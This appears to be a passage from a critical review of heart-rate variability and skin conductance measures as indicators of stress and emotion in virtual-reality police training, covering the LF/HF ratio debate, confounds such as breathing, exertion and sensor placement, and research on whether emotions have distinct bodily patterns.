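A third measure depends on how quickly the intervals rise and fall. Spectral analysis treats the series of intervals as a sum of waves and calculates the power in each frequency band, which is the part of the total variance due to waves in that band. The low-frequency (LF) band usually runs from 0.04 to 0.15 hertz, or waves lasting about 7 to 25 seconds. The high-frequency (HF) band runs from 0.15 to 0.40 hertz, or waves lasting about 2.5 to 7 seconds, and includes ordinary breathing rates.

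LF/HF = power from 0.04 to 0.15 Hz / power from 0.15 to 0.40 Hz

The physiologists Pagani, Malliani and their co-workers proposed this ratio as a measure of the balance between the two nervous branches. *Interpretation of Heart Rate Variability* explains the reasoning that the ten-second waves in heart rate follow blood-pressure waves driven by the sympathetic branch, while the parasympathetic branch produces the waves that follow breathing. Other researchers went further and used the ratio to measure stress. *Effects of Vibroacoustic Stimulation on Psychological, Physiological, and Cognitive Stress*, for example, treats a low ratio as a sign of a relaxed response.

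In *The LF/HF ratio does not accurately measure cardiac sympatho-vagal balance*, Billman (2013) argues that the proposal rests on four false assumptions: that LF power is mainly sympathetic, that HF power is purely parasympathetic, that activity in one branch always falls when activity in the other rises, and that their effects simply add up. His evidence is strongest against the first assumption. Blocking the parasympathetic branch removes at least half of LF power. Exercise increases sympathetic activity but lowers LF power. Directly recorded sympathetic nerve activity does not correlate with LF power in healthy people or in patients with heart failure.

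He also recalculates the results of an experiment in which Randall and colleagues cut the parasympathetic nerves to the heart and blocked sympathetic signals with a drug. The ratio rose from 1.1 to 8.4. On the usual interpretation, this would mean extreme sympathetic dominance, even though neither branch was controlling the heart.

Billman illustrates the arithmetic with a rough model, where P and S stand for parasympathetic and sympathetic activity:

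LF/HF = (0.5P + 0.25S) / (0.9P + 0.1S)

With parasympathetic activity (P) and sympathetic activity (S) both at 1, the ratio is 0.75. Doubling P lowers it to 0.66, and so does halving S. Doubling both leaves it at 0.75. Billman objects that different changes can produce the same ratio, but a defender could reply that a measure of balance should behave this way, since doubling P shifts the balance as much as halving S does. A stronger objection is that the ratio changes so little. Doubling S and halving P together is a fourfold shift towards the sympathetic side, yet it raises the ratio only from 0.75 to 1.15. Ordinary changes in breathing could easily hide a shift of that size.

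The main evidence for the ratio comes from experiments that tilt people from lying towards standing, which increases sympathetic activity and reduces parasympathetic activity. LF power, as a share of LF and HF combined, rises with the angle of tilt, although the correlations rarely exceed 0.7. Some drug studies also found that blocking sympathetic signals lowers LF power. Malliani and Pagani have answered their critics, and Shaffer and Ginsberg accept that the ratio may estimate the balance between sympathetic and parasympathetic activity under controlled conditions.

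This defence is narrow because tilting moves the two branches in opposite directions, the only situation where a balance makes sense, and people in a tilt experiment are not talking or walking about. Even at seated rest, according to *A focus on the assessment of the autonomic function*, LF power comes mainly from parasympathetic activity and the blood-pressure reflex. Quigley and colleagues, writing for the Society for Psychophysiological Research, conclude that using the ratio as an index of balance is "no longer tenable". A training system that presents LF/HF as a scale from calm to stressed therefore relies on an interpretation that the field's guidelines reject.

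### Breathing, speech, posture and exertion

Slow, deep breathing makes the breathing waves in heart rate larger, even if the average level of parasympathetic activity stays the same. It can also move them from one band to the other. An officer who takes 15 breaths a minute produces waves at 0.25 hertz, in the HF band. If he slows to six breaths a minute to steady himself, the waves move to 0.1 hertz, in the LF band. HF power falls and LF power rises, so LF/HF goes up and the display shows more stress while he is using a calming technique. RMSSD is less affected by breathing rate but still responds to it, which also matters for training that uses heart-rate variability as feedback on breathing. A breathing sensor would help. Billman cites a review in which only about half of human studies controlled breathing rate and 11 per cent controlled depth.

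Speech causes a similar problem, because people breathe in quickly between phrases and let the air out slowly as they talk. Quigley and colleagues say that comparing periods of speaking with periods of silence is problematic, and suggest using a non-stressful conversation as the baseline. That would suit de-escalation training, where the officer could first talk to the virtual character about something harmless.

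The baseline should also match the scenario in posture, because standing up reduces parasympathetic activity and increases sympathetic activity. In *A Psychophysiological Model of Firearms Training in Police Officers*, Muñoz, Quintero and colleagues (2020) recorded the baseline while officers stood silently, wearing the headset and holding the virtual weapon. This suits a shooting exercise, but the silence would be a flaw for a scenario with a lot of conversation.

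Exertion is harder to correct for. Ghazzal and colleagues report that RMSSD drops below 5 ms at roughly 50 to 60 per cent of maximum oxygen uptake and hardly changes at higher intensities. An officer working at that level has almost no variability left for fear to reduce. Breathing may also become too fast for the HF band, and heart rate drifts upwards even when the workload is constant. Variability can stay low for some time after hard exercise, so the order of the day's training sessions may affect the result.

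### Fitness, caffeine, medication and age

A meta-analysis of 16 randomised trials, cited by Ghazzal and colleagues, found that exercise training raised three measures of heart-rate variability (SDNN, RMSSD and HF power) in healthy adults. A fit officer may therefore appear calmer on these measures than an unfit colleague who feels the same.

Caffeine has a less predictable effect. It has lowered parasympathetic measures in people who seldom drink it, made no detectable difference in regular drinkers, and raised HF power in some other studies. A trainer could ask everyone to skip coffee, but that might make the session less normal for regular drinkers. Poor sleep and alcohol the night before more clearly tend to lower variability, which is a problem for a workforce on night shifts.

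Medication can act directly on the nerve signals that these measures depend on. Drugs that block parasympathetic signals generally lower variability, although low doses can raise it. Beta-blockers, which block sympathetic signals to the heart, have raised variability in patients with heart disease. But Orini and colleagues found lower variability among beta-blocker users without cardiovascular disease, after adjusting for resting heart rate and other risk factors. The reasons people take the drug may explain some of the difference. A trainer would have to ask officers about their prescriptions to learn that medication might be affecting the readings, and would still have no simple correction to apply.

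Age also affects heart-rate variability. In one study of 260 healthy people that Ghazzal and colleagues describe, RMSSD in the sixth decade of life was 47 per cent of its level in the second. A single pass mark would therefore penalise older officers. An agency also cannot look up the right mark for each group, because Brozat, Böckelmann and Sammito (2025), who reviewed 58 studies of normal values in *Systematic Review on HRV Reference Values*, report that there are still no generally accepted ones.

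Comparing an officer's readings with his own earlier ones avoids many of these problems. Quigley and colleagues have more confidence in changes within one person over a short period than in differences between people, if breathing and posture stay similar. Keeping them similar is difficult in a scenario where the officer walks through a house and argues with someone.

### Stress and particular emotions

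Stress lowers heart-rate variability on average. Ghazzal and colleagues report that acute psychological stress reduces RMSSD and HF power, two measures of variability, and they cite a meta-analysis of 37 studies that found variability sensitive to both acute and chronic stress. Variability is therefore worth recording in research on training, where averaging over many officers can show whether one version of a scenario is more stressful than another. It is much weaker evidence that a particular officer is stressed because, as Ghazzal and colleagues point out, identical values can come from quite different underlying states.

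The evidence that these measures can identify a particular emotion is even weaker. Large pooled analyses have found low RMSSD and HF power in both anxiety disorders and major depression, which feel very different. Low variability is therefore not specific to fear, and physical exertion and caffeine can also affect readings. People also differ in how their sympathetic and parasympathetic activity changes in response to the same stressor, so two equally frightened officers may produce different readings.

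Breathing complicates the laboratory evidence on emotion too. Quintana and Heathers (2014), in *Considerations in the assessment of heart rate variability in biobehavioral research*, ask whether changes in the heart during social and emotional experiments partly result from changes in breathing. A frightening film may make people breathe faster, which by itself lowers variability. In the mental health scenario that Muñoz and colleagues used in 2024, the man in crisis picks up a frying pan to protect himself. An officer whose RMSSD falls at that moment may be afraid of the man, annoyed at having let things escalate, or taking a breath to tell him to put the pan down.

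## Skin conductance

Heart rate is hard to interpret partly because two branches of the autonomic nervous system control it. Skin conductance largely avoids this problem because the sweat glands receive almost all their nerve signals from one of them, the sympathetic branch. A rise in skin conductance is therefore good evidence of sympathetic activity, provided the sensor is working. It is weaker evidence of emotion, since the same branch makes people sweat when they are hot, busy or surprised.

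### From nerve to microsiemens

The signal starts in the brain, mainly in the hypothalamus, and travels down the spinal cord and out along thin sympathetic fibres, which carry it slowly. Benedek and Kaernbach (2010), in *Decomposition of skin conductance data by means of nonnegative deconvolution*, give estimates of 1.1 seconds for the signal to reach the fingertips and another third of a second for the gland to react. Sweat then fills a duct that leads to the surface. Some of it soaks into the outer layer of skin, and if the pressure is high enough, the pore opens and sweat comes out. Both processes make the skin conduct electricity better.

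The sensor applies a small, constant voltage between two electrodes and measures the current:

conductance = current / voltage

The unit of conductance is the siemens, which equals one ampere per volt. Skin conductance is given in microsiemens (µS), or millionths of a siemens. If half a volt drives a current of 5 microamperes through the skin, the conductance is 10 µS.

Most sympathetic nerves release noradrenaline at the organ they control. Those that supply the sweat glands release acetylcholine, the usual messenger of the parasympathetic branch, but *Sympathetic signals beneath the surface* still classes them as sympathetic. Drugs that block acetylcholine can therefore weaken the skin conductance signal. In *Validity of electrodermal activity-based measures*, Van der Mee, Gevonden and colleagues (2021) excluded people who took such drugs or antidepressants from a study of 112 healthy adults.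 A police agency cannot easily exclude its officers on these grounds.

Sympathetic activity in the skin is also only a rough guide to sympathetic activity elsewhere. In van der Mee's study, changes in palm sweating explained about a fifth of the variation in a measure of sympathetic influence on the heart.

### Level and response

Researchers separate the recording into the skin conductance level, which is the slowly changing background value, and skin conductance responses, which are brief increases that rise quickly and fade slowly. Each response corresponds to one burst of activity in the sympathetic nerves.

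Researchers usually count a skin conductance response as a reaction to an event if it begins no sooner than one second and no later than three to five seconds after the event, and if it rises by at least a minimum amount, usually between 0.01 and 0.05 µS. Its amplitude is the rise from the trough just before it to its peak. Researchers also count the responses that they cannot tie to any event. People at rest typically have one to three of these a minute and highly aroused people 20 to 25, according to figures that van Lier, Pieterse and colleagues (2019) cite in *A standardized validity assessment protocol for physiological signals from wearable technology*.

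The rule works well when events are far apart. Suppose instead that a door bangs and a man shouts two seconds later. The skin conductance level is 5.00 µS beforehand, and each event produces a response of 0.40 µS that begins 1.5 seconds after the event.

| Seconds after the bang | Added by the bang | Added by the shout | Reading (µS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 5.00 |
| 2.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 5.25 |
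| 3.5 | 0.40 | 0 | 5.40 |
| 4.5 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 5.63 |
| 5.5 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 5.74 |
| 6.5 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 5.68 |
| 7.5 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 5.61 |

The instructor sees only the last column. It rises from one trough to one peak, so under the rule, it counts as a single response of 0.74 µS. Because the rise began before the man shouted, all of it is recorded as a reaction to the bang. A large response to the bang with no response to the shout could look much the same. If the shout came four seconds after the bang, it would produce a separate peak, but the rise would start on the falling slope of the first response, so its score under the rule would be 0.33 µS instead of 0.40 µS.

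Software can detect and separate responses better by working backwards from the trace to the nerve bursts that probably produced it. Benedek and Kaernbach tested their version on people who heard loud noises 4 to 32 seconds apart. It found a response to 87 per cent of the noises, compared with 78 per cent for the ordinary rule, and it could separate responses that began as little as 0.7 seconds apart. But it can't identify what caused each response. During an argument, an officer may hear an insult, shift his weight and think of a reply in the same second, and the software can't tell which of these he responded to.

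Responses also affect the level. Benedek and Kaernbach estimate that the slow part of a response takes about 22 seconds to fade by half, so responses in quick succession add up. They suggest that much of what researchers score as a change in level may be left over from recent responses.

### Arousal, novelty and effort

In their 1993 picture study, Lang and colleagues found that skin conductance varied with how aroused people said they were. Newer work supports this, though the relation is weak from one moment to the next. In *Coherence and divergence in autonomic‐subjective affective space*, Cuve, Harper and colleagues (2023) showed 51 people 56 photographs chosen to range from very unpleasant to very pleasant. Skin conductance responses were larger for pictures that people rated as more arousing and for those they rated as more unpleasant. When the researchers entered both ratings in one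 model, neither predicted the response, because the unpleasant pictures also tended to be the arousing ones. Arousal ratings and skin conductance were more closely related when people felt bad, but this varied a lot between individuals. These findings would not let an instructor tell from the size of a response whether the feeling was pleasant.

Much of the bodily activity in that experiment did not correspond to either rating. Cuve and colleagues think it resembles the orienting response, a reaction to anything new or significant. An experiment by van Lier and colleagues shows the effect of novelty more directly. Participants heard 26 identical beeps, and the responses at their fingers shrank by about 4 per cent with each one. If each response was 4 per cent smaller than the one before, the last was little more than a third of the first. An officer who repeats a scenario may likewise respond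 less because he knows what is coming, even if he has not learned to handle it.

Van der Mee's volunteers went through 26 conditions in one session, including mental tests, housework and exercise. In the singing test, they learned that they would soon have to sing aloud for a recording. These are some of the averages:

| Condition | Responses per minute, palm | Level, palm (µS) | Level, wrist (µS) |
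|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting quietly | 5.1 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| Waiting to sing | 13.6 | 14.8 | 1.8 |
| Standing quietly | 8.1 | 10.5 | 2.1 |
| Pretending to wash dishes | 16.9 | 12.9 | 2.9 |
| Jogging | 18.5 | 17.6 | 3.4 |
| Walking slowly after the jog | 16.9 | 18.1 | 5.3 |

Pretending to wash dishes produced more responses than waiting to sing, although some of those responses may have come from the electrodes moving. Adding numbers under time pressure also raised the rate, to 13.9 responses a minute, but the volunteers were competing for money, so the study cannot separate the effect of mental effort from that of stress.

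Level and response rate can also change in opposite directions. When the volunteers repeated the adding task after the housework, their response rate was lower than the first time (11.6 a minute) but their level was higher (16.0 µS against 14.6). The second attempt would therefore seem more stressful than the first if judged by level, but less stressful if judged by response rate.

### Heat, movement and poor contact

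According to *From Sudoscan to bedside*, sweat glands on the palms and soles improve grip, while those on the rest of the body mainly cool it. *Innovations in Electrodermal Activity Data Collection and Signal Processing* adds that the palm and sole glands respond more to psychological stimuli than to heat. A wristband sits over glands that mainly cool the body, so some researchers use it to estimate whether people are too warm. *Wearable Sensing for Personal Thermal Comfort in the Built Environment* counts 17 studies that did this by measuring skin conductance with Empatica wristbands, a brand that is also common in emotion research. Sweating often starts before people notice the heat.

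Body armour traps heat and adds weight, so an officer wearing it may sweat more as the session goes on without becoming more alarmed. Exertion also has a delayed effect. In van der Mee's study, skin conductance level at the wrist was highest during the slow walk after the jog, probably because the body was still getting rid of heat. An officer who runs up a flight of stairs and then talks calmly to someone at the top could therefore have his highest reading during the conversation.

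Contact between electrode and skin causes other errors. A loose electrode can make the reading drop suddenly, sometimes to zero. Electrode gel can spread over time, which enlarges the measured area and raises the reading. Dry electrodes, the kind in most wristbands, use no gel but need some sweat beneath them to work. Van der Mee's volunteers had already worn their wristbands for about a day, but if an officer puts one on just before a scenario, the reading may climb only because moisture is collecting under the band.

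Many recordings are unusable even in good conditions. Peeters, Dirks and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Assessment of Wrist-Worn Electrodermal Activity Measurement*, tested 53 people in a quiet, temperature-controlled laboratory and had to exclude 12 of them because one of their two sensors gave a faulty signal.

Readings can also drift. During the first four mental tests in van der Mee's study, the average level at the wrist fell from 2.0 to 1.7 µS, while the level at the palm stayed well above its resting value. Someone with only the wrist data might have concluded that the tests were relaxing.

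### Wrist against palm

The palm is a better site than the wrist for measuring skin conductance, but Gamboa, Varandas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Electrodermal Activity Analysis at Different Body Locations* that it is a poor place for a sensor when people need their hands. Police trainees need theirs to use a radio, open a door or handle a weapon. A wrist sensor leaves the hands free, but the wrist has only about a fifth as many sweat glands per unit area as the palm.

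Studies disagree sharply on how well wrist readings match those from the hand. Van Lier and colleagues cite an early prototype whose wrist readings correlated with finger readings at 0.93 to 0.99. In their own test of the Empatica E4 wristband, the average correlation was 0.25. Van der Mee and colleagues found average correlations between wrist and palm of 0.31 for skin conductance level and 0.42 for the number of responses. *Wrist-Worn Sensor Validation for Heart Rate Variability and Electrodermal Activity Detection*, which tested people in a stressful driving task, found no relevant correlation, though the finger recordings were often faulty too. *Development of a Small Footprint Device for Measuring Electrodermal Activity*, a small study, found that conductance rose sharply at the palm when a base jump began but barely changed at the wrist.

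Some of the disagreement probably comes from how much people were sweating. Payne and colleagues, whom van Lier and colleagues cite, found that only 30 per cent of responses at the fingers were matched by a response at the wrist, but this rose to 72 per cent during a stress task. Strong stressors are also easier to detect. The E4 registered a clear increase when people prepared to sing, but it did not register the responses to beeps that the finger sensor picked up.

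Skin conductance readings depend on the device as well as where on the body it is worn. Peeters and colleagues put two sensors on the same wrist, about a centimetre apart, and the signals had an average correlation of only 0.30. One was the EmbracePlus, Empatica's replacement for the E4, which it discontinued in 2025. Both sensors registered a strong reaction when people walked a virtual plank 80 storeys up. During a milder task, naming colours under time pressure, the EmbracePlus registered an increase on only two of four measures. De-escalation training often depends on moments closer in intensity to the milder task, such as a change in someone's tone of voice.

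In their 2024 study, Muñoz and colleagues placed an EmotiBit sensor on the officers' wrists and cited earlier work as showing that the wrist gives results comparable to the palm. The evidence as a whole is weaker than that. They analysed skin conductance level, the measure that performed worst at the wrist in van der Mee's study. *Validation of the EmotiBit wearable sensor for heart-based measures* compared the EmotiBit with a sensor on the palm and found insufficient agreement on every skin conductance measure, although the EmotiBit was on the upper arm, which may be a worse site than the wrist.

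### People who barely respond

Some people produce few measurable responses or none. Van Lier and colleagues classed 17 of their 77 participants (22 per cent) as non-responders after inspecting the recordings. Benedek and Kaernbach excluded 7 of their 48 participants (15 per cent) for responding to fewer than half of the noise bursts, though some of these may have got used to the noise. In van der Mee's study, everyone responded at the palm in most conditions, but 23 per cent had no detectable response at the wrist in at least half of them. A scoring method designed for the wrist reduced that to 10 per cent.

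The rate of non-response varies with the stimulus, the recording site and the scoring rule. But if even one officer in ten has a nearly flat trace for reasons unrelated to how he feels, a system that rewards low readings will pass some officers because their sweat glands respond weakly.

### What a personal baseline corrects

Subtracting an officer's own resting value removes a large source of error, because it corrects for stable differences in skin and sweat glands, including any average differences between demographic groups. In van der Mee's study, differences between people accounted for 81 per cent of the variation in skin conductance level at the palm, and the 26 conditions for only 6 per cent. A raw level therefore depends much more on who is being measured than on what is happening to them. For the number of responses, differences between people accounted for 15 per cent of the variation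 and the conditions for 46 per cent.

The baseline does not correct for anything that changes after it is recorded, such as heat, exertion, sensor drift or a loosening strap, or for differences in how strongly people react. The baseline itself can also be wrong, because an officer who is nervous about the exercise will start high and have less room to rise.

How a system compares skin conductance with the baseline also matters. If it flags any level above 1.5 times the baseline, an officer who starts at 10 µS is flagged only after a rise of more than 5 µS. For an officer who starts at 0.2 µS, about the median that Peeters and colleagues recorded with the EmbracePlus, a rise of just over 0.1 µS is enough.

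Another common method is to scale each person's readings from 0 to 1, as Mavridou and colleagues did with facial muscle activity. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) also use this method in *FEEL*, which compares emotion classifiers on 19 datasets, 14 of them recorded with the E4. With skin conductance, the scaling can magnify noise. If a non-responder's readings vary by only 0.02 µS all session, the highest still becomes a 1, the same score as another officer's peak reading during a moment of panic.

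### A rise during an encounter

Suppose an instructor has a clean recording from the palm of an officer standing still in a cool room, and a skin conductance response begins two seconds after the man in the scenario picks up a frying pan. The instructor can say that the officer's sympathetic nerves became more active at about the time the pan appeared, and that the officer was probably more aroused or more attentive than a moment earlier. If the response had begun the moment the man reached for the pan, the pan could not have caused it, because the nerve signal takes more than a second to reach the hand.

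The instructor cannot conclude from a skin conductance response that the officer was afraid, that the feeling was unpleasant or that he was losing control. Quickly noticing a possible weapon, which the training is supposed to teach, could produce the same response. If the officer is wearing a wristband sensor and has just climbed the stairs in a vest, even the claim about arousal is doubtful. A flat trace may mean that the officer is calm, that he seldom shows these responses, or that the electrodes are not touching his skin properly.

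## Whether each emotion has its own bodily pattern

Autonomic specificity is the idea that each emotion produces its own combination of changes in the autonomic nervous system. Neither a raised heart rate nor a rise in skin conductance can identify fear by itself, but a combination of signals might do better. For example, if fear raised heart rate and cooled the fingers, while anger raised heart rate and warmed them, measuring both heart rate and finger temperature could distinguish the two. Psychologists have argued about autonomic specificity for more than a century, and any system that infers an officer's emotion from a chest strap and a wristband depends on some version of it.

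### From James to Kreibig

William James proposed in 1884 that an emotion is the feeling of the bodily changes that follow when a person perceives something exciting. This seems to require different changes for different emotions, since otherwise the emotions would all feel alike. Walter Cannon objected in 1927 that the autonomic nervous system responds in much the same way whatever the emotion.

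Both sides now cite James. Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018) point out in *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* that he did not think every instance of a named emotion shared one set of bodily changes, and they quote his remark that "Fear of getting wet is not the same as fear of a bear".

The modern case for specificity owes a lot to a 1983 paper in Science by Paul Ekman, Robert Levenson and Wallace Friesen, whose title states that autonomic activity distinguishes among emotions. Siegel's team later coded its heart-rate results for 16 people. Heart rate rose by about half a standard deviation in anger and a quarter in fear, rose slightly less than in fear in happiness and sadness, and fell a little in disgust. Supporters usually explain such differences by arguing that each emotion evolved to prepare the body for a problem our ancestors often faced, such as a rival or a predator.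 Constructionists reply that the body prepares for an action, and that people act differently in the same emotion. A frightened officer may run, freeze or keep talking, and these make different demands on the heart.

Sylvia Kreibig's 2010 review covered 134 studies of 16 emotions and concluded that the evidence for distinct patterns was strong. She summarised the "modal", or most typical, response for each emotion. Siegel and colleagues object that she did not give larger studies more weight or define "modal" numerically. A modal response also doesn't show how often studies found the opposite.

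Kreibig divided some emotions into sub-forms. In her scheme, heart rate falls in one kind of sadness and rises in another, and it rises in disgust at contamination but falls in disgust at mutilated bodies. These divisions could explain why studies of "sadness" or "disgust" disagree, but each new sub-form also makes the theory harder to test.

### What the pooled experiments show

Earlier attempts to pool the evidence reached different conclusions. In 2000, John Cacioppo and colleagues reviewed 22 studies and found little sign that each emotion has its own bodily pattern, while Gerhard Stemmler found some differences between anger and fear in 2004. In 2011, Heather Lench and colleagues claimed support for distinct emotions. *The Hundred-Year Emotion War* (Lindquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2013) criticized that analysis. Lench's team had combined all the bodily measures into one overall score,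 which cannot show whether emotions differ in their patterns.

Siegel and colleagues searched for experiments published from 1950 to 2013 and ended up with about 200, involving 8,443 people. Each experiment had tried to induce an emotion in healthy adults, for example with a film, music, a memory or harassment during a task, and had compared at least one autonomic measure with a baseline. There were enough results to analyse anger, fear, sadness, disgust and happiness, along with inductions designed to be neutral. The team expressed each result as a standardised change:

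d = (average during the induction − average at baseline) / standard deviation

If heart rate has a standard deviation of 10 beats a minute, a d of 0.5 means a rise of 5 beats. These are the average changes for the measures most relevant to police training, plus breathing rate. An asterisk means the average could not be distinguished from zero.

| Measure | Anger | Fear | Sadness | Disgust | Happiness | Neutral |
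|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.07* | 0.33 | 0.21* |
| Heart-rate variability (high-frequency) | −0.18* | 0.45* | −0.02* | 0.09* | 0.19* | −0.09* |
| Skin conductance level | 0.19* | 0.19* | 0.18* | 0.25 | 0.35 | −0.13* |
| Skin conductance responses | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.15* |
| Breathing rate | 1.47 | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.08* | 0.47 | −0.09* |

Anger and fear raised heart rate by almost the same amount. The difference would be 0.3 beats a minute if the standard deviation were 10 beats. Happiness and sadness feel clearly different, but they were also very close on heart rate, breathing rate and skin conductance responses. Skin conductance responses increased in all five emotions, so they help to distinguish emotion from a neutral state but do little to identify which emotion it is.

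Disgust is the best candidate for an exception, because skin conductance responses increased while heart rate barely changed. The 12 heart-rate results for disgust agreed unusually well, which counts against the possibility that Kreibig's two kinds of disgust had opposite effects that cancelled each other out. Breathing rate rose more in anger than in fear, but this comparison relies on only five results for anger and six for fear, and the uncertainty ranges around the two averages overlap. Experimenters tended to induce anger with active tasks and sadness with passive ones, so the tasks may explain some of the difference between those two emotions.

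The table probably overstates the effects, because journals may be more likely to publish clear results. When the researchers modelled a severe bias of this kind, the average change across all measures fell from 0.51 to 0.35 for anger and from 0.30 to 0.14 for sadness.

### Disagreement between experiments on the same emotion

The averages are less useful because individual experiments vary widely around them. In one anger experiment with 60 people, heart rate rose by about 1.3 standard deviations, but in another with 53 people, it fell by about half a standard deviation.

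The results of small experiments differ by chance, so Siegel and colleagues used a statistic called I² to estimate what share of the variation between results was not due to chance. For heart rate, it was 65 per cent in anger, 83 per cent in fear, 46 per cent in sadness and 34 per cent in happiness. For breathing rate, it was at least 90 per cent in both anger and fear. A high I² means that something other than small samples is making the results differ, but because it is a proportion, it doesn't necessarily mean that the results are far apart.

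Levenson and others blame flaws in the experiments, such as inducing only weak emotions or measuring the wrong few seconds. Siegel's team tested some of these explanations by coding how each study induced emotion, the length of its baseline, the rigour of its recording and other features. No group of features explained more than about 5 per cent of the variation. However, the codes were fairly crude and could not show whether any participant had really been afraid.

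Siegel and colleagues, who include Lisa Feldman Barrett, prefer the constructionist explanation, which they call the population hypothesis. They compare an emotion category to a biological species, whose members vary and need not match the average. The results fit this hypothesis well, but it would have been hard to contradict, because it allows for average changes or none, and for a distinctive statistical pattern or none. Researchers could test it more strictly by deliberately varying the situation and predicting how the body should respond. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that few of the available experiments did this.

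Their analysis also leaves some versions of specificity untested. Kreibig, Levenson and Stemmler have suggested that anger and fear may differ in how much the blood vessels resist blood flow, how deeply people breathe, or how active the stomach is, but too few experiments had recorded these measures. The missing data are a reasonable defence of the theory, but little help to a training system that records heart rate and skin conductance.

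### Classifiers that beat chance

Two emotions can have the same average on every measure and still differ in how the measures combine. For instance, heart rate and skin conductance might rise together in fear, while in anger only one rises at a time. Multivariate classification can find such differences. A program learns a rule from many measures at once, using examples labeled with the correct emotion, and then applies the rule to new examples.

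The best-known positive result is from Kragel and LaBar's *Multivariate pattern classification reveals autonomic and experiential representations of discrete emotions* (2013). They used film and music clips to induce fear, anger, sadness, surprise, contentment and amusement in healthy volunteers, and recorded skin conductance and heart, breathing and stomach activity. Their classifier correctly identified the emotion from these signals 58 per cent of the time, whereas guessing would be right 17 per cent of the time if all six were equally common. The errors also suggested that the signals varied with the category of emotion, not only with how pleasant or arousing the clips were.

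This is hard to reconcile with Cannon's idea of a uniform response, as are the results of other experiments. *Autonomic Differentiation of Emotions* reports that a classifier could distinguish the emotions of 50 students who watched films and listened to music. *Multivariate Discrimination of Emotion-Specific Autonomic Nervous System Activity* found a pattern for every emotion it tested except disgust. That exception fits poorly with the pooled averages, in which disgust looked the most distinctive.

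Kragel and LaBar's classifier had only six possible answers and was still right just 58 per cent of the time, so it would be a poor basis for telling an officer what he felt. It was right 88 per cent of the time when it used the volunteers' own reports of their feelings.

Siegel's team also tested a classifier on 241 sets of results from the pooled experiments. It sorted them into the five emotions and neutral, and was right in 76 cases, or 31.5 per cent. Labelling every case "anger" would have scored 31.1 per cent, because 75 of the cases were anger. The classifier identified only 4 of the 37 fear cases. The test was hard because more than half the measurements were missing and had to be estimated, and each case was a group average. The result is therefore weak evidence about what a good recording of one person might reveal, but better evidence that experiments on the same emotion do not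 share an obvious pattern.

### Why 58 per cent is not a fingerprint

A program that classifies emotions successfully may have learned to recognise the clips used to evoke them. Fast music, for example, may speed up breathing whether it is meant to frighten or amuse. If only one or two clips represent each emotion, the program can score well by detecting those clips' physical effects. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization* adds that researchers typically choose stimuli that separate the emotions as clearly as possible. Fear and anger are likely to be easier to distinguish in such a set than in a doorstep argument, where an officer may feel some of each.

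A more surprising possibility is that the classifier is right every time although no instance of the emotion matches its pattern. Suppose that there are three measures, each of which either rises or stays the same:

| Episode | Heart rate | Skin conductance | Breathing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger 1 | rises | rises | same |
| Anger 2 | rises | same | rises |
| Anger 3 | same | rises | rises |
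| Fear 1 | rises | same | same |
| Fear 2 | same | rises | same |
| Fear 3 | same | same | rises |

A classifier that labels an episode "anger" when at least two of the three measures rise will classify all six correctly. On average, each measure rises in two thirds of the anger episodes and one third of the fear episodes, so a report might describe the anger pattern as "all three up", even though none of the three angry people showed that pattern. Siegel and colleagues illustrate that an average need not match any individual case with the average American middle-class family, which had 3.13 members in 2014.

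This means that an accurate classifier does not prove that anger has a bodily essence. A police trainer might reasonably not care, because the "at least two" rule would be useful if it worked for every new officer in every new scenario, whatever anger turned out to be. But nobody has shown that such rules work for new people and scenarios. According to Siegel and colleagues, an experiment by Stephens, Christie and Friedman (2010) used the same clips and methods as Kragel and LaBar and also classified emotions successfully, but the two experiments found different patterns, so a system built on the rule from one could fail in the other.

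Inducing each emotion by more than one method within the same experiment would help show which part of a bodily pattern belongs to the emotion and which to the film or memory that produced it. *Autonomic Patterns of Emotion across Multiple Contexts* (2015) notes that few studies have examined the effects of the induction method.

### Patterns that last a few seconds

Most of the experiments above compare an average over the whole induction with a baseline. If real emotions last only seconds, averaging over a 90-second clip could blur their patterns. In *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions*, Pasquini, Noohi and colleagues (2022) therefore analysed eight bodily signals second by second in 45 healthy people with an average age of 74. Each person watched five clips, meant to produce awe, sadness, amusement, disgust and nurturant love. The disgust clip showed someone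 removing wax from an ear.

The researchers averaged the signals across people and used a clustering program to group similar moments, without labels showing which clip each moment came from. This produced five bodily states, and each clip had its own dominant state. One state covered every second of the awe clip, and another covered 92 per cent of the sadness clip.

The match was much looser in individuals. If people had divided their time equally among the five states, each would have taken up 20 per cent. This is how much time they spent in the state associated with each clip:

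| Clip | Averaged signals | Individuals, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Awe | 100% | 43% |
| Sadness | 92% | 30% |
| Amusement | 78% | 45% |
| Disgust | 67% | 28% |
| Nurturant love | 87% | 24% |

The individual figures still show some regularity. The states usually lasted two to six seconds, so a slower analysis might have missed them. But each emotion had only one clip, and everyone saw the clips in the same order, so it is impossible to separate the effect of the emotion from that of the clip or the time spent in the experiment. Weaker versions of the states also appeared while people sat quietly before the clips began. Detecting the "awe" state for two seconds would therefore be poor evidence that someone felt awe.

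Pasquini and colleagues doubt that they found the one bodily pattern that identifies any emotion. They also found no link between how long people spent in a state and how strongly they said they felt the emotion, but the three-point scale people completed after each clip may have been too coarse to reveal one.

### Whether feelings and bodily responses rise and fall together

Psychologists use the term "coherence" for how closely a bodily signal follows a person's feelings. It matters because a trainer wants to know what the officer felt, and a signal can respond reliably to a scenario without following the officer's feelings. In the picture experiment by Cuve and colleagues, heart rate and pupil size followed people's ratings hardly better than skin conductance did.

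Heart rate slowed when a picture made people feel worse and rose when it made them feel better. The pooled averages for fear and anger might lead a trainer to expect the opposite. Both results may be correct, because looking at an unpleasant photograph for six seconds is very different from being harassed during a task. But software cannot treat a rising heart rate as a sign of unpleasant feeling in every situation.

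Pupils and skin conductance responses were both larger for pictures rated more arousing, but neither measure predicted the other from picture to picture. An eye tracker that measures pupil size might therefore flag different moments than a wristband that measures skin conductance.

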